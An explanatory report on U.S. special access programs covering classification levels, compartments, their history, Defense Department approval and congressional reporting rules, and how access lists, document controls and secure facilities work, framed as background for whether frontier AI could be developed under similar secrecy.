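# Special access programs and compartmented secrecy in weapons development, and whether frontier AI could be run this way

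## What special access programs are and why they exist

A special access program (SAP) is a classified U.S. government program with access restrictions and safeguards beyond those normal for information at its classification level. Agencies use SAPs to develop weapons, gather intelligence and carry out sensitive military operations. Comparable controls protected the U-2 spy plane, the Corona photographic satellites and the F-117 stealth fighter. Some people now propose similar secrecy for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems under development.

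A special access program (SAP) is a set of extra rules that officials apply to information they have already classified. One program can hold material at several classification levels. Outsiders often mistake a SAP for a level of its own, as *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, a trade-press account in The War Zone, points out.

### Classification levels, clearances and need-to-know

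American officials classify national security information by the harm its disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels. An official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* (1997) reported that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. Security staff call material at these levels "collateral" if no further controls apply.

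Under the order, people may see such material only if an agency has found them eligible for access at that level (a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) defines need to know as a determination that a person requires specific classified information to do, or help with, lawful government work.

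A clearance is a judgment that a person can be trusted with information at a given classification level. Need-to-know is the further requirement that the person needs a particular piece of that information for their work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine sonar does not need to read about satellite cameras, even though the same clearance would be sufficient for both subjects.

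For ordinary classified material, whoever holds a document usually checks that a colleague has the right clearance and then decides whether the colleague needs to see it. The Joint Security Commission (1994), a panel that advised the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, calls this discretionary need-to-know in *Classification Management*. The commission noted a common perception that the regular system has no provision for limiting which cleared people get access. The weak point is leaving the second decision to the holder. The holder can refuse, but the person asking has passed the same background check and may well be senior, and nobody has drawn up a list in advance of who may see the document.

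The Moynihan Commission reported that officials had argued for decades over how well people follow the need-to-know rule, and that computer networks had made it harder to enforce. Its example was Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal version of the internet, where cleared staff could reach a range of classified material they might not need. In 1997, an estimated three million government and industry employees could mark information as classified, a power open to virtually anyone with a clearance. A Top Secret marking keeps out people the government has not vetted, but it doesn't limit how many vetted people learn a particular secret, and any one of them might be careless or disloyal.

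### How a SAP differs from sensitive compartmented information

In a special access program (SAP), someone with authority over the program decides who gets access, rather than the individual holder of the information. The program keeps a list of approved people, and no one else gets in, whatever their clearance. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires officials to limit access to the minimum number of people necessary. A candidate must have a valid need to know and the right clearance, meet further personnel security requirements, and be someone who will contribute to carrying out or overseeing the program. Other security measures vary widely between programs. The Moynihan Commission found that they ranged from a simple roster of approved names to specially protected buildings and elaborate plans for concealment and deception.

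The intelligence agencies have a parallel arrangement called sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Joint Security Commission described SCI as data about sophisticated technical collection systems, the information those systems collect, and information about or derived from particularly sensitive methods of collection or analysis. Each SCI control system covers one type of collection or information. It contains compartments, which are named bodies of information open only to people individually approved for them, and the compartments contain subcompartments. Defense Department SAPs now nest in much the same way, with "umbrellas" at the top.

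Both arrangements therefore do the same basic thing, and some writers use "special access program" for both. But SCI protects how the United States gathers intelligence and what it learns by doing so, while a Defense Department SAP most often protects a weapon or a technology. The authority for SCI comes partly from the National Security Act of 1947, in which Congress charged the Director of Central Intelligence with protecting "sources and methods", while SAPs rest on a series of presidential orders on classification. Directives from the Director of Central Intelligence set common rules for SCI, though agencies applied them unevenly and often went beyond them. The Joint Security Commission found in 1994 that each SAP manager was free to write the program's security rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* sorts classified information into separate categories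 of collateral, SCI and SAP.

The Joint Security Commission pointed out that these overlays have an odd consequence. Secret information inside an SCI compartment gets more protection than Top Secret information outside any compartment, although by definition losing the Top Secret information would do more harm. How hard information is to leak depends largely on its compartment rather than its classification level.

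Officials also restrict access without formal compartments, using a "bigot list" of the named people who may see a given secret. They have used these lists to protect spies' identities and war plans, including the plan for strategic nuclear war and the battle plan for the invasion of Iraq during the Gulf War. Defense officials maintained that a war plan was a "planning document" and so not a "program", which kept such lists out of the senior reviews that SAPs had to pass. Any count of SAPs therefore understates how much government work is restricted by access lists.

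### Kinds of program, and what each one hides

The Defense Department long sorted its SAPs into three broad categories: intelligence, acquisition, and operations and support (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Acquisition SAPs cover the research, development, testing and purchase of new technology. The department's security training center estimates that they make up 75 to 80 percent of all SAPs, according to The War Zone. Intelligence SAPs protect especially sensitive intelligence and counterintelligence operations, and operations and support SAPs protect sensitive military activities. The categories partly reflected how programs were funded. Under an older U.S. Air Force instruction, operations and support programs receive no research or procurement funds, and intelligence programs draw on intelligence budgets.

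These labels are now slightly less prominent. In its 2024 rules, the department sorts programs by how widely it intends to share them. "Joint Force Integration" SAPs are for wider use across the armed forces, while "Strategic Enabler" SAPs stay with a narrower group. For weapons development, the acquisition category still matters most.

SAPs also differ in how much the government admits about them. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines an acknowledged SAP as one whose existence officials affirm but whose specific details, such as technologies, materials and techniques, stay classified. The B-21 Raider bomber is an example. In an unacknowledged SAP, officials reveal the program's existence only to people authorized to know of it. The RQ-170 drone was unacknowledged until the government officially disclosed it.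 People inside and outside government have called such programs "black". A waived SAP is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the standard reporting to Congress, so only a few members hear of it.

Black programs can cover things other than weapons. For more than thirty years, the government ran a special access program to maintain a relocation site for all of Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. It declassified the site's existence only in 1994.

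A special access program may hide how something works, that it exists, or what it costs, and each requires its own controls. These distinctions make the degrees of acknowledgment easier to understand.

Keeping the workings of a technology secret mostly means controlling the people who already know about it. Access lists, secure rooms and document rules can do this even when the program itself is widely known. The public knows that the B-21 exists, for example, but someone who wanted to defeat it would still need its technical details. The Joint Security Commission thought this protection was justified for a technology that gives "a significant battlefield edge" and that an adversary could copy or counter after learning key details.

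Hiding a program's existence is harder because the controls must work on people who never come near the secret, such as neighbors, suppliers and reporters. Managers therefore use cover, a false or partial public explanation for a site, a job or a payment. In the 1990s, agencies paid to install "sterile" telephones so that nobody could connect a contractor with the government. The commission found one contractor with 200 sterile telephones and 318 secure lines of two other kinds. It also found that one military service routinely used cover for its restricted acquisition programs, regardless of the threat to each one, and critics told it that much cover hid things the news media had already reported widely. There is still a real argument for concealing existence, because an opponent who does not know that a fragile intelligence method exists has no reason to take countermeasures or feed it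 false information.

The third thing a SAP can conceal is its cost, through controls on budget documents. According to The War Zone, funding for acknowledged SAPs is mostly unclassified and appears in the federal budget, while the government either classifies the funding of unacknowledged ones or hides it among other items. One agency may also pay for a program that another runs, and the Moynihan Commission observed that this made it difficult even to count the programs or total the spending. An acknowledged program can still keep its spending vague, but an unacknowledged program can't have a published budget line with its name on it, because that would reveal that the program exists.

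### Where the system came from

Compartmented secrecy was in use before the term "special access program" existed. During the Second World War, the managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided the work into compartments so that most employees knew only their own part. Congress later set separate legal rules for nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of atomic weapons is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, without an official having to decide so. The Energy Department came to limit access to this information further through thirteen categories called Sigmas.

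Other secrets depended on presidential orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first order on classification in March 1940, and a 1951 order extended the authority to classify to civilian agencies. These orders set up classification levels, and a collection of improvised access lists and markings grew up beside them in the 1950s and 1960s.

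The War Zone traces special access labels to 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower abolished a classification level called "Restricted". By its account, officials had used that marking to keep material from cleared people who had no need to know it, and some departments then replaced it with informal "special access" labels. This explanation is probably incomplete, since Restricted was the lowest level and an unlikely choice for the most sensitive projects. There is better evidence that agencies invented their own labels. A congressional committee reported in 1973 that many agencies were using dozens of unauthorized labels and stamps for special access and distribution, and that some of these agencies had no authority to classify anything.

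By then President Richard Nixon had formalized the practice in Executive Order 11652, signed on March 8, 1972, which supplied the framework for the present SAP system. Through the 1970s the Defense Department used SAPs almost entirely for acquisition. It later added SAPs for intelligence and for operations and support. Growth was rapid in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade there were about 200 Defense Department SAPs and an estimated 800 SCI compartments.

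### Why officials wanted something beyond Top Secret

The Joint Security Commission gave the fullest official explanation for this growth in 1994, in a section on SAPs titled "Lacking Faith in the System". Top Secret classification is supposed to protect information whose loss would do exceptionally grave damage. According to the commission, officials believed that it could not, because the ordinary system left need-to-know decisions to individual discretion and gave nobody a way to control which cleared people saw a given secret. They used SAPs to compensate. As their confidence in the ordinary system declined during the 1980s, they moved more and more information into SAP and SCI compartments, where a program manager could decide who got access.

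The current rules follow the same reasoning. Under Executive Order 13526, unless a statute requires a SAP, an official may create one only after finding that specific information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable, and that the normal criteria for access at its classification level, even Top Secret, are not enough to protect it. The number of people with access must also be reasonably small.

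The commission's report of what officials believed is good evidence of why they created SAPs, but it doesn't establish whether compartments keep secrets better. The commission also recorded that many people believed officials had motives besides distrust. These were to build a specialized group of experts, to simplify procurement, and to limit oversight and so speed development. Several of these motives could apply to the same program, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which mattered most.

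One case the commission described suggests that the sensitivity of information did not always determine how tightly it was protected. Two military services and the Energy Department were all working on the same technological application. One service ran a Top Secret SAP whose security rules included protection by deadly force. The other ran a Secret SAP with little more than tight need-to-know rules. The Energy Department treated its work as ordinary Secret information and let those who held it decide who else could see it. The three managers knew about each other's programs but refused to agree on a common standard. Either the strictest program had more security than it needed, or the other two had too little.

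The commission proposed merging the three classification levels into one, with two degrees of protection. Most material would remain under discretionary need-to-know. A limited amount would be restricted to people on a centrally controlled access list, under a single set of rules instead of each manager's own. Although the commission was very critical of SAPs, it wanted to keep their central feature, the access list. The government kept the three levels. Nearly three years later, the Moynihan Commission found that the government had not adopted the single set of security standards for SAPs either.

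## How a program is approved, funded and reported to Congress

The Department of Defense has since brought its SAPs under a single structure. In September 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a directive, which names the officials responsible for SAPs, and an instruction, which sets out the procedures. Both implement Executive Order 13526, and together they cover a program from the first request for extra secrecy to its closure.

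### The test, and the officials who apply it

The Department of Defense directive keeps the executive order's test for SAP protection. There must be an exceptional threat or vulnerability that ordinary safeguards cannot meet, or a statute must require the protection. The directive doesn't define "exceptional", so the outcome depends heavily on who makes the judgment.

A "cognizant authority" requests SAP protection and then manages its use. This is usually the head of a military department or another senior Pentagon official, whom the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has designated in writing. Each SAP also has an "oversight authority", who checks that the work stays within its approved scope and that programs don't duplicate one another. The oversight authorities are the under secretaries for research and engineering, acquisition and sustainment, policy, and intelligence and security, and the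 director of the department's Special Access Program Central Office. One official can be both the cognizant and the oversight authority for a program. The Department of Defense instruction then requires that official to coordinate with all the other oversight authorities, which is a weaker check than a separate reviewer.

The central office runs the system day to day. Its director is a general, an admiral or a senior civilian who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. The office keeps a single register of everyone with SAP access and every accredited facility, and writes the guides on what to classify in each group of programs.

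Three committees review proposals. The working group, chaired by the central office's director, does most of the reviewing. Its voting members run the SAP offices of the four under secretaries, the military departments, the Joint Staff and the special operations staff. The comptroller, the general counsel and the department's independent cost analysts send non-voting representatives. If members disagree, the question goes to the Senior Review Group, which has no chair, and then if necessary to the Special Access Program Oversight Committee, chaired by the Deputy Secretary. The comptroller, the general counsel and the head of cost analysis are full members of that committee, and their representatives sit on the Senior Review Group. The people most likely to object to a program's cost or legality therefore gain a formal say once a dispute goes beyond the working group. The general counsel also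 reviews any plan to create a new umbrella, compartment or sub-compartment. Any recommendation to the Deputy Secretary must include dissenting members' views.

Special access programs (SAPs) are arranged in a hierarchy, with umbrellas that group similar secrets at the top and compartments and sub-compartments below them. Some of these elements hold secrets, while others exist only to organize the hierarchy. Under the rules, officials should place each secret at the lowest possible tier. Because every element counts as a SAP, and officials can add elements without adding weapons, the number of SAPs is a poor measure of how many secret weapons exist.

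### From request to closure

Suppose that Air Force engineers find a new way to hide an aircraft's heat from missile sensors, and the service wants a SAP to protect it. The Air Force first asks the central office to open a "project", which gets a number and a place under a holding umbrella for new secrets. Within 45 days it must submit a plan. The Department of Defense instruction lists what the plan has to contain, including:

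- a plain-language description of what needs protecting, and an explanation of why ordinary controls are not sufficient;
- the proposed classification level, and whether the program should be acknowledged;
- a proposed place in the tree;
- conditions for sharing the secret with military commanders and foreign governments;
- criteria for ending the protection.

The working group then assesses the plan. If an existing SAP already covers similar secrets, the central office's director can add the new method to it with the group's agreement. The director can also create a new compartment or sub-compartment, unless the secret is "new and novel" or needs its own umbrella, in which case the Deputy Secretary decides. If the group finds that the method fails the test, the project ends. If nobody has made a decision after 210 days, the project goes to termination automatically unless a senior official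 has granted a waiver. The deadline prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming a permanent program by neglect.

Officials expect new umbrellas and compartments to be rare. Before they create an umbrella, they must notify the congressional defense committees in writing and wait 30 days. The instruction states this wait only for umbrellas, though it treats every compartment and sub-compartment as a SAP in its own right. When a secret is placed under an existing umbrella, the instruction requires the central office to notify the committees of the change but sets no waiting period. Most new secrets are likely to be added this way.

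Once officials expect a secret capability to have a military effect within 36 months, they must begin telling planners at the combatant commands, which run military operations around the world and would use the capability in a war. At least 18 months before the planned first operational use, the service must nominate the capability for formal release to those commands and include a legal review of the weapon. Officials must then reconsider whether it needs SAP protection.

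Every year, the cognizant authority confirms that a program's secret still needs protection, the oversight authority reviews the program, and the oversight committee makes the final assessment. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, described an older rule under which a SAP ended automatically after five years unless officials re-established it. That rule put the burden on whoever wanted the secrecy to continue. An annual review happens more often, but officials can renew hundreds of programs in one sitting without examining any of them closely.

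To close a program, the cognizant authority submits a proposal to the working group. The director can approve closing a compartment, but closing an umbrella requires the Deputy Secretary's approval. More often, officials remove a single capability from a compartment and leave the compartment in place. The closure plan must cover contracts, audits, property, classified documents and what the department will tell the public, and the SAP controls stay until all of this is finished. Closure does not make the secret public. Officials either archive the program, so that it keeps its old protections and only a few SAP offices can open it, or terminate it, usually after moving the information to ordinary classified channels or to another SAP.

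### Secret money in a public budget

Inside the Pentagon, SAPs go through a restricted version of the normal budget process. Each cognizant authority plans and budgets for its own programs, the comptroller leads the budget reviews, and the cost analysts give the Secretary an independent estimate of each capability's cost.

The money is much harder to follow from outside. In 1989 Maroni described several ways secret spending appeared in the defense budget. Some programs had published names that revealed nothing about them, such as BERNIE, an Air Force research program. A secret feature of an otherwise open aircraft might have no budget line because it was funded from the aircraft's own budget. Officials deliberately disguised other programs. Most national intelligence spending also passed through the defense appropriations bill. Congressional committees put the details in classified annexes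 to the annual bills. All members could ask to read the annexes on intelligence, but their personal staff could not.

There was no official unclassified total for SAP spending. Press accounts that drew on two independent research groups put "black" spending at $5.5 billion in fiscal year 1981 and at perhaps $24 billion to $35 billion in the request for fiscal year 1990. Both figures overstate spending on weapons SAPs because they include some intelligence programs. Together they imply a roughly four- to sixfold rise over nine years. The House Armed Services Committee reported an eightfold rise between 1981 and 1986 alone, but it did not publish the figures behind its calculation. The services said SAP funding was falling between 1987 and 1991. Nobody outside the classified system could reconcile these estimates at the time, and they are a poor guide to spending today.

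A few large projects moving into production, rather than many new secret programs, could have driven most of the rise, because a weapon usually costs much more to build in numbers than to design. Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, said that a "major part" of the money went to the B-2 stealth bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile.

### How Congress came to legislate

In early 1987, several members of Congress responded to this growth by proposing new laws. Some feared that the B-2 would repeat the troubles of the B-1B, an earlier bomber. Others suspected that officials used special access to avoid purchasing rules or hide mismanagement. In 1985 the Stilwell Commission, which reviewed Pentagon security, had said that such abuse was possible but had found no real evidence of it. Some defense analysts attributed the interest in Congress to members' worry about losing control of money they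 could spend in their districts.

An inspection report from 1987 gave the critics more evidence. The Defense Investigative Service, which inspected security at defense contractors, reviewed 101 SAPs at 607 contractor facilities. According to the House committee, inspectors found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people responsible for policing them. They also found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected. A Pentagon official called the finding about illegitimate programs "completely wrong". Even so, the Secretary of Defense convened a review panel and accepted 40 of its 42 recommendations in September 1987.

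Members also argued about cost. The government admitted that the B-2 existed but did not publish its cost. Aspin and the committee's senior Republican, William Dickinson, argued in 1986 that officials could declassify 70 percent of special access spending without harming national security. The Pentagon replied that an adversary could learn from even a budget total which fields of research the United States had chosen and whether it had made a breakthrough in them. Maroni thought this might be valid for programs whose existence the Pentagon denied, but less so for programs the public already knew to be major weapons. This seems right, because a sudden rise in spending on an unknown sonar project could reveal a great deal, whereas the price of a well-known bomber would reveal much less about how to detect it.

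Congress passed three of the proposals in December 1987, as part of the annual defense authorization act. Aspin's amendment required regular cost and schedule reports to Congress on the B-2, the Advanced Cruise Missile and the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, which later became the Navy's A-12 Avenger II. It also stated, in nonbinding language, that publishing their basic costs and schedules would not harm national security. In December 1988 the Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per B-2, which it raised to $532 million six months later.

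The other two amendments, from Representative Barbara Boxer and Senator Lowell Weicker, covered SAPs in general. They became section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which is still the main law on SAP reporting. At first it only required the department to tell Congress about programs, including those already under way. In 1990 Congress added a rule, effective October 1991, that no SAP may start until 30 days after the defense committees are notified. This gave the committees a month to object, though the law does not require their approval.

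### What section 119 requires

Section 119 requires the department to report on all SAPs by March 1 each year. The report must include the total amount requested for them and, for each program, a brief description, the main milestones, the actual cost of every past year, the estimated total cost, and estimated costs for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. In a separate report due by February 1, the department must justify each new SAP and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. It must also tell the committees at least 14 days before it changes a program's classification or makes secret information about it public, unless circumstances are exceptional.

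The Secretary of Defense may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. This is the legal basis for waived SAPs. The Secretary must decide case by case and still give the information, with a justification, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The law defines these as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses and the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so at most twelve legislators receive it. The Department of Defense instruction also gives access to each committee's staff director and one security manager, and extends the same access to the intelligence committees for programs within their remit. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve access for anyone else.

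The waiver applies only to the contents of the reports, and section 119 gives the Secretary no power to waive the 30-day wait. Under the text of the law, the defense committees should therefore learn that every new SAP exists, even if only a dozen members learn what it does.

Access to non-waived SAPs is wider. Every member of a defense committee may see all those within that committee's jurisdiction. Other members of Congress may ask for access, but if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. Members' personal staff get no access. Under the Department of Defense directive, a contractor may not give SAP material to a member of Congress without the central office director's approval. The department therefore controls much of how Congress could learn that something has gone wrong.

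### What has changed since

Congress has cut back part of this system, apparently to reduce paperwork. According to the Section 809 Panel, which advised on reforming defense purchasing, the defense act for fiscal year 2016 told the Pentagon to list the reports that such acts required, and the act set a date for those requirements to end. The next year's act extended some of them. According to the notes to section 119 in the U.S. Code, the requirements for both annual SAP reports ended on December 31, 2021. The paragraphs describing those reports are still in the law, so a reader who skips the notes would assume that they are still required. It is unclear whether a later act has revived the requirement, or whether the department sends the reports anyway. The 30-day wait and the 14-day notice do not depend on these reports and still apply.

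The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (section 119), in a copy checked in August 2026, lists no amendment after 2001. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved parts of the law on nuclear weapons into title 10 but did not amend section 119.

A neighboring section of the U.S. Code bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs, that the committees could see when the defense act for fiscal year 2022 became law. The same section applies similar notice rules to programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter set of access restrictions that officials can use instead of a SAP. Without those rules, an official could avoid reporting a program by choosing the lighter restrictions. The Secretary may skip the 30-day wait for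 these programs if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm, but must justify the decision to the committees within 10 days.

### Programs outside the Defense Department

Other laws apply much the same reporting rules to other agencies. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. The agency's administrator may waive the 30-day wait itself if waiting would harm national security, a power that section 119 does not give the Secretary of Defense. The chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees still receive the information and the reasons for the waiver.

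A 1993 law requires most other departments to report their special access programs to Congress. Since a 2018 amendment, it has directed these reports to the leaders of Congress, the committees that authorize and fund each department, and the main government oversight committee of each house. A department head may waive the reporting of particular details but must then give those details to the same committees, so the waiver does little to narrow the audience. The law excludes the intelligence agencies, whose budgets the intelligence committees review.

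In March 2022 Congress tried to close the remaining gaps with a section of the U.S. Code for any part of the federal government that the other laws miss. It covers SAPs and "any similar sensitive program", including one set up at the president's direction. Only four people receive the reports: the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader. They are party leaders with little time to study a technical program, so this oversight is narrow. But the law also bars an agency from spending any money on such a program until the agency's head has briefed all four, whereas section 119 requires only notice and a 30-day wait before a program starts.

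## How compartments, access lists and secure facilities work

A compartment's secrecy depends on detailed rules about people, documents and rooms. Most of these rules are in the security manual that the Department of Defense issued in January 2025, which replaced three older volumes on general procedures, personnel and physical security. Suppose that the Air Force's new method for hiding an aircraft's heat now has its own compartment, and that an aircraft company needs an engineer to work on it.

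### Nomination and read-in

The company cannot assign the engineer to this work on its own. Each classified contract includes a security specification, and for SAP work an addendum names the programs that the contract covers. The company's staff can get access only to those programs. The engineer cannot nominate herself, so a sponsor who is already in the compartment must then submit a program access request that explains why the work requires her.

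A candidate for access to a special access program must be a U.S. citizen, though she may hold a second nationality. She also needs a final clearance at the program's level and must take part in continuous vetting, the checks that continue after she receives a clearance. She fills in a screening questionnaire unless she has done so in the past year. If she falls short on clearance or vetting, her sponsor can write a "letter of compelling need" describing her unique skills and explaining why nobody else can readily do the job.

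Several officials then consider the request. A vetting official checks the file and may recommend further review, but cannot reject the candidate. The government's manager for the program confirms her need to know. The program security officer assesses any risk, and consults counterintelligence specialists if she answered "yes" to a question on the form. An access approval authority, who must be a government employee, makes the decision. If this official finds that she does not need access, the refusal is final, but her sponsor can submit a new request with a fuller justification.

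The person who argues for a candidate's need to know wants her on the team, and officials further from the engineering may find the argument hard to challenge. The review is probably better at identifying untrustworthy people than people who don't need access.

Some programs also cap the number of people with access. The SAP office that manages the program gives each organization a set of numbered slots, called billets, and ties them to particular jobs. If every billet is full, an engineer who needs access presumably has to wait until someone leaves or the office adds another. A military reservist who also works for a contractor takes up two billets, one for each role, so that officials can end one role's access without ending the other's.

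Once the engineer is approved, she goes through the read-in. She first signs an indoctrination agreement, which is an enforceable contract with the government. A security officer then briefs her on what the compartment protects and how to protect it. She has to sign first because the briefing itself contains secrets. If she refuses, she gets no access and the officer reports the refusal. She repeats the training every year.

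### Security officers and carve-out contracts

Two officers are mainly responsible for security where she works. The program security officer works for the government and oversees security for one or more SAPs. The contractor's security officer works for the company, with the program security officer's approval, and must be routinely present at the facility. This officer writes the local procedures, trains staff, reports changes in their employment, and carries out a self-inspection every year. Since the company pays this officer's salary, government inspections are an important check.

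The Department of Defense manual requires those inspections at least every two years. If inspectors rate the facility unsatisfactory in a core area, such as document accountability or cybersecurity, work in that area stops at once until the company fixes the problem, unless the SAP office allows it to continue.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the successor to the Defense Investigative Service, inspects contractors on most classified contracts. Under a carve-out contract, the military department or Pentagon office that manages the program inspects the contractor instead, but it must still tell the agency which activities or areas it has taken over.

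Carve-outs limit how many people know about a program, but they also leave the organization that wants the weapon to check the security of the company building it. The inspectors who exposed the gaps in contractor oversight in 1987 came from outside the programs. Inspectors who answer to a program's managers may be less willing to report failures on that scale.

This arrangement will soon be normal for SAP work. The agency still oversees SAP security under some contracts, but it must hand that responsibility to the managing departments and offices by July 31, 2029. The transfer does not cover ordinary classified material under the same contracts. An employee who suspects fraud or waste in a SAP may not use the ordinary hotline. She must report it through a channel that the program's security director provides, but she doesn't need her managers' permission.

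### Classification guides, markings and document control

The engineer uses classification guides to find out which parts of her work are secret. One guide covers matters common to all SAPs, such as how to protect the number of people in a program. Each umbrella has its own guide, and each compartment that holds secrets has an annex with tables classifying specific items. She might use the annex to check whether the temperature of an exhaust part is SAP information, ordinary Secret information or unclassified.

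She then has to mark what she writes. The marking volume of the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2013) requires every page to show the classification level, the words "Special Access Required" or the abbreviation SAR, and the program's nickname or code word. Each paragraph has a shorter label, which makes it easier to separate SAP information from material that more people may see. In one of the volume's invented examples, the page heading is "SECRET//SAR-RAZOR DUST" and the paragraph label is "S//SAR-RZD". Documents from waived programs also carry the word "WAIVED". The 2025 manual does not list the marking volume among those it replaces, but it is unclear whether the volume is still in force.

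Some material is not SAP information but could still give a program away. For example, an otherwise harmless purchase record might reveal that a certain supplier is helping to hide the heat from aircraft. Under the Department of Defense manual, officials can mark such material "Handle Via Special Access Channels Only" (HVSACO). This is a handling instruction rather than a classification level, and it can apply to unclassified documents. Anyone who has been read in to at least one SAP and needs the material may see it without further approval. Staff may not send it over unclassified networks or discuss it on ordinary telephones, but they may send unclassified HVSACO documents by First-Class Mail. According to the manual, the marking impedes cooperation between agencies, and the central office may remove it for that reason.

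Staff must account for every Top Secret SAP document, storage device and piece of hardware, and for Secret items if the program's SAP office requires it. A log records each item's copy number, page count, storage place and custodian, and every time someone receives, copies, sends or destroys it. A separate sheet lists everyone who has seen a Top Secret item. Once a year, the custodian and a second person with access to the program, but from outside the custodian's chain of supervision, must visually check every item. Organizations with very large holdings can ask to check only a sample. Two people must destroy each accountable item and sign a certificate, and two people must normally carry Top Secret SAP material between facilities.

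These controls suit paper because an inventory can reveal a missing copy, but it may not reveal that someone has copied a computer file. The manual exempts electronic files from the log and from receipts while they are on an approved computer system. Access controls within the system protect them instead, along with the suspension of accounts left unused for a set period of up to three months. Watermarks identify printed Top Secret pages. Engineers now do most of their design work on computers, so the strictest tracking probably covers a small part of what a weapons program produces.

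### Building and accrediting a facility

The engineer will normally do this work in a special access program facility (SAPF), a room or building accredited for SAP information. The physical security volume of the Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015), which the 2025 manual replaced, required these facilities to prevent and detect attempts by unauthorized people to see, hear or enter, or to gain access by technical means. The construction standards come from those for SCIFs, the equivalent facilities for SCI.

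A company must hold a facility clearance, an official finding that it may have access to classified information, before it can have a special access program facility (SAPF). It then submits its plans to a government accrediting official, who must approve the design and the construction security plan before building starts. During construction, a site security manager controls access and inspects the work, and staff photograph each phase. If foreign workers take part, the security plan must include measures to reduce the risk. The accrediting official can also ask for technicians to watch the construction and the workers. The official inspects the finished SAPF before accrediting it, and inspectors must return at least every three years.

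When several compartments share one SAPF and some of the people there belong to only one of them, the Department of Defense manual requires a separate compartmented area inside the SAPF, with its own controls on sight, sound and entry. Officials can accredit temporary SAPFs for up to 12 months. They can also approve SAP discussions in a private office or conference room within a SCIF, which reduces the need for new construction.

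Anyone who wants protection above the standard needs a waiver from the SAP office, even if the risk seems to justify the extra protection. This makes it harder for managers to set their own levels of protection, as the Joint Security Commission found them doing in 1994.

### Working inside the facility

The engineer leaves her phone outside because the rules generally ban personal devices that store, record or transmit information. She may take in a calculator, a car key fob or a simple fitness tracker without a camera, microphone, cellular connection or Wi-Fi. Officials review medical devices and must seek legal and personnel advice before refusing one. The facility must also have procedures for searching bags and vehicles on the way in and out, to deter people from removing classified material or bringing in banned items, though searches can't detect information people have memorized.

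Computers and telephones need approval for both the classification level and the particular SAP. An engineer therefore can't email a drawing to a colleague with the right clearance if their shared network is not authorized for her compartment. Encryption must meet the National Security Agency's standards for national security systems.

Electronic equipment also gives off unintended signals that may let an eavesdropper work out what it is processing. Security specialists call the study of these signals TEMPEST. Countermeasures include shielding the room and keeping equipment that handles classified information apart from equipment that does not, so that secrets don't leak into telephone or power lines. Every SAPF must have a TEMPEST review, but not every facility has to use these countermeasures. A specialist recommends the most cost-effective one that would contain the signals, and if the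 SAP office does not adopt it, an official there must accept the risk in writing.

### Visits, changes of task and read-out

If the engineer needs to visit another contractor on the program, the government's program manager usually has to approve the trip. For visits between a main contractor and its subcontractors, the company's manager can approve it. Staff at the other site check her access in a central database and may turn her away if they can't confirm it. When someone without access enters the SAPF, a person who works there and has access must escort them, and a rotating light may warn everyone else. Emergency crews may enter without clearance, and security staff debrief them as soon as possible afterwards.

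She can keep her access when she changes jobs only if both organizations agree, she completes an updated questionnaire, and she still works on the same contract. Otherwise she needs a new nomination, as she would to join a different compartment. If she is assigned elsewhere for more than 180 days, officials end her access unless she still needs it there.

When someone no longer needs access to a compartment, a security officer "reads her out," formally ending her access. She returns all program material, learns what she may put on her résumé, and gets a contact for future questions. She signs an acknowledgment, but her original nondisclosure agreement still binds her unless the government releases her in writing. If she refuses to sign, the officer debriefs her aloud in front of a witness and reports the refusal as a security incident.

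Reading someone out ends their access to documents and rooms, but they keep their knowledge. Billets limit only how many people have access at one time, so the number who have ever had it grows with turnover. If a compartment has 100 billets and replaces 20 people a year, about 300 people will have known its secrets after ten years.

### After a security incident

If the engineer finds her phone in her bag while inside the SAPF, she must report it immediately, and the program security officer must hear about it within 24 hours. An inquiry official then determines what happened, whether it exposed SAP information, and whether it was an infraction or a violation, the more serious of the two.

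The SAP office should have an initial report and a recommendation within 10 business days of the program security officer learning of the incident. It can let the engineer keep her access (with or without extra training), temporarily bar her from further SAPs, or suspend her. The final report is due within 30 business days of the first notification, and the office has another 14 to announce its decision. It may reinstate her, continue the suspension, debrief her for cause, or permanently revoke her eligibility. She could wait nearly nine weeks for the outcome. She can usually ask for reconsideration, unless a senior official certifies that this would harm national security.

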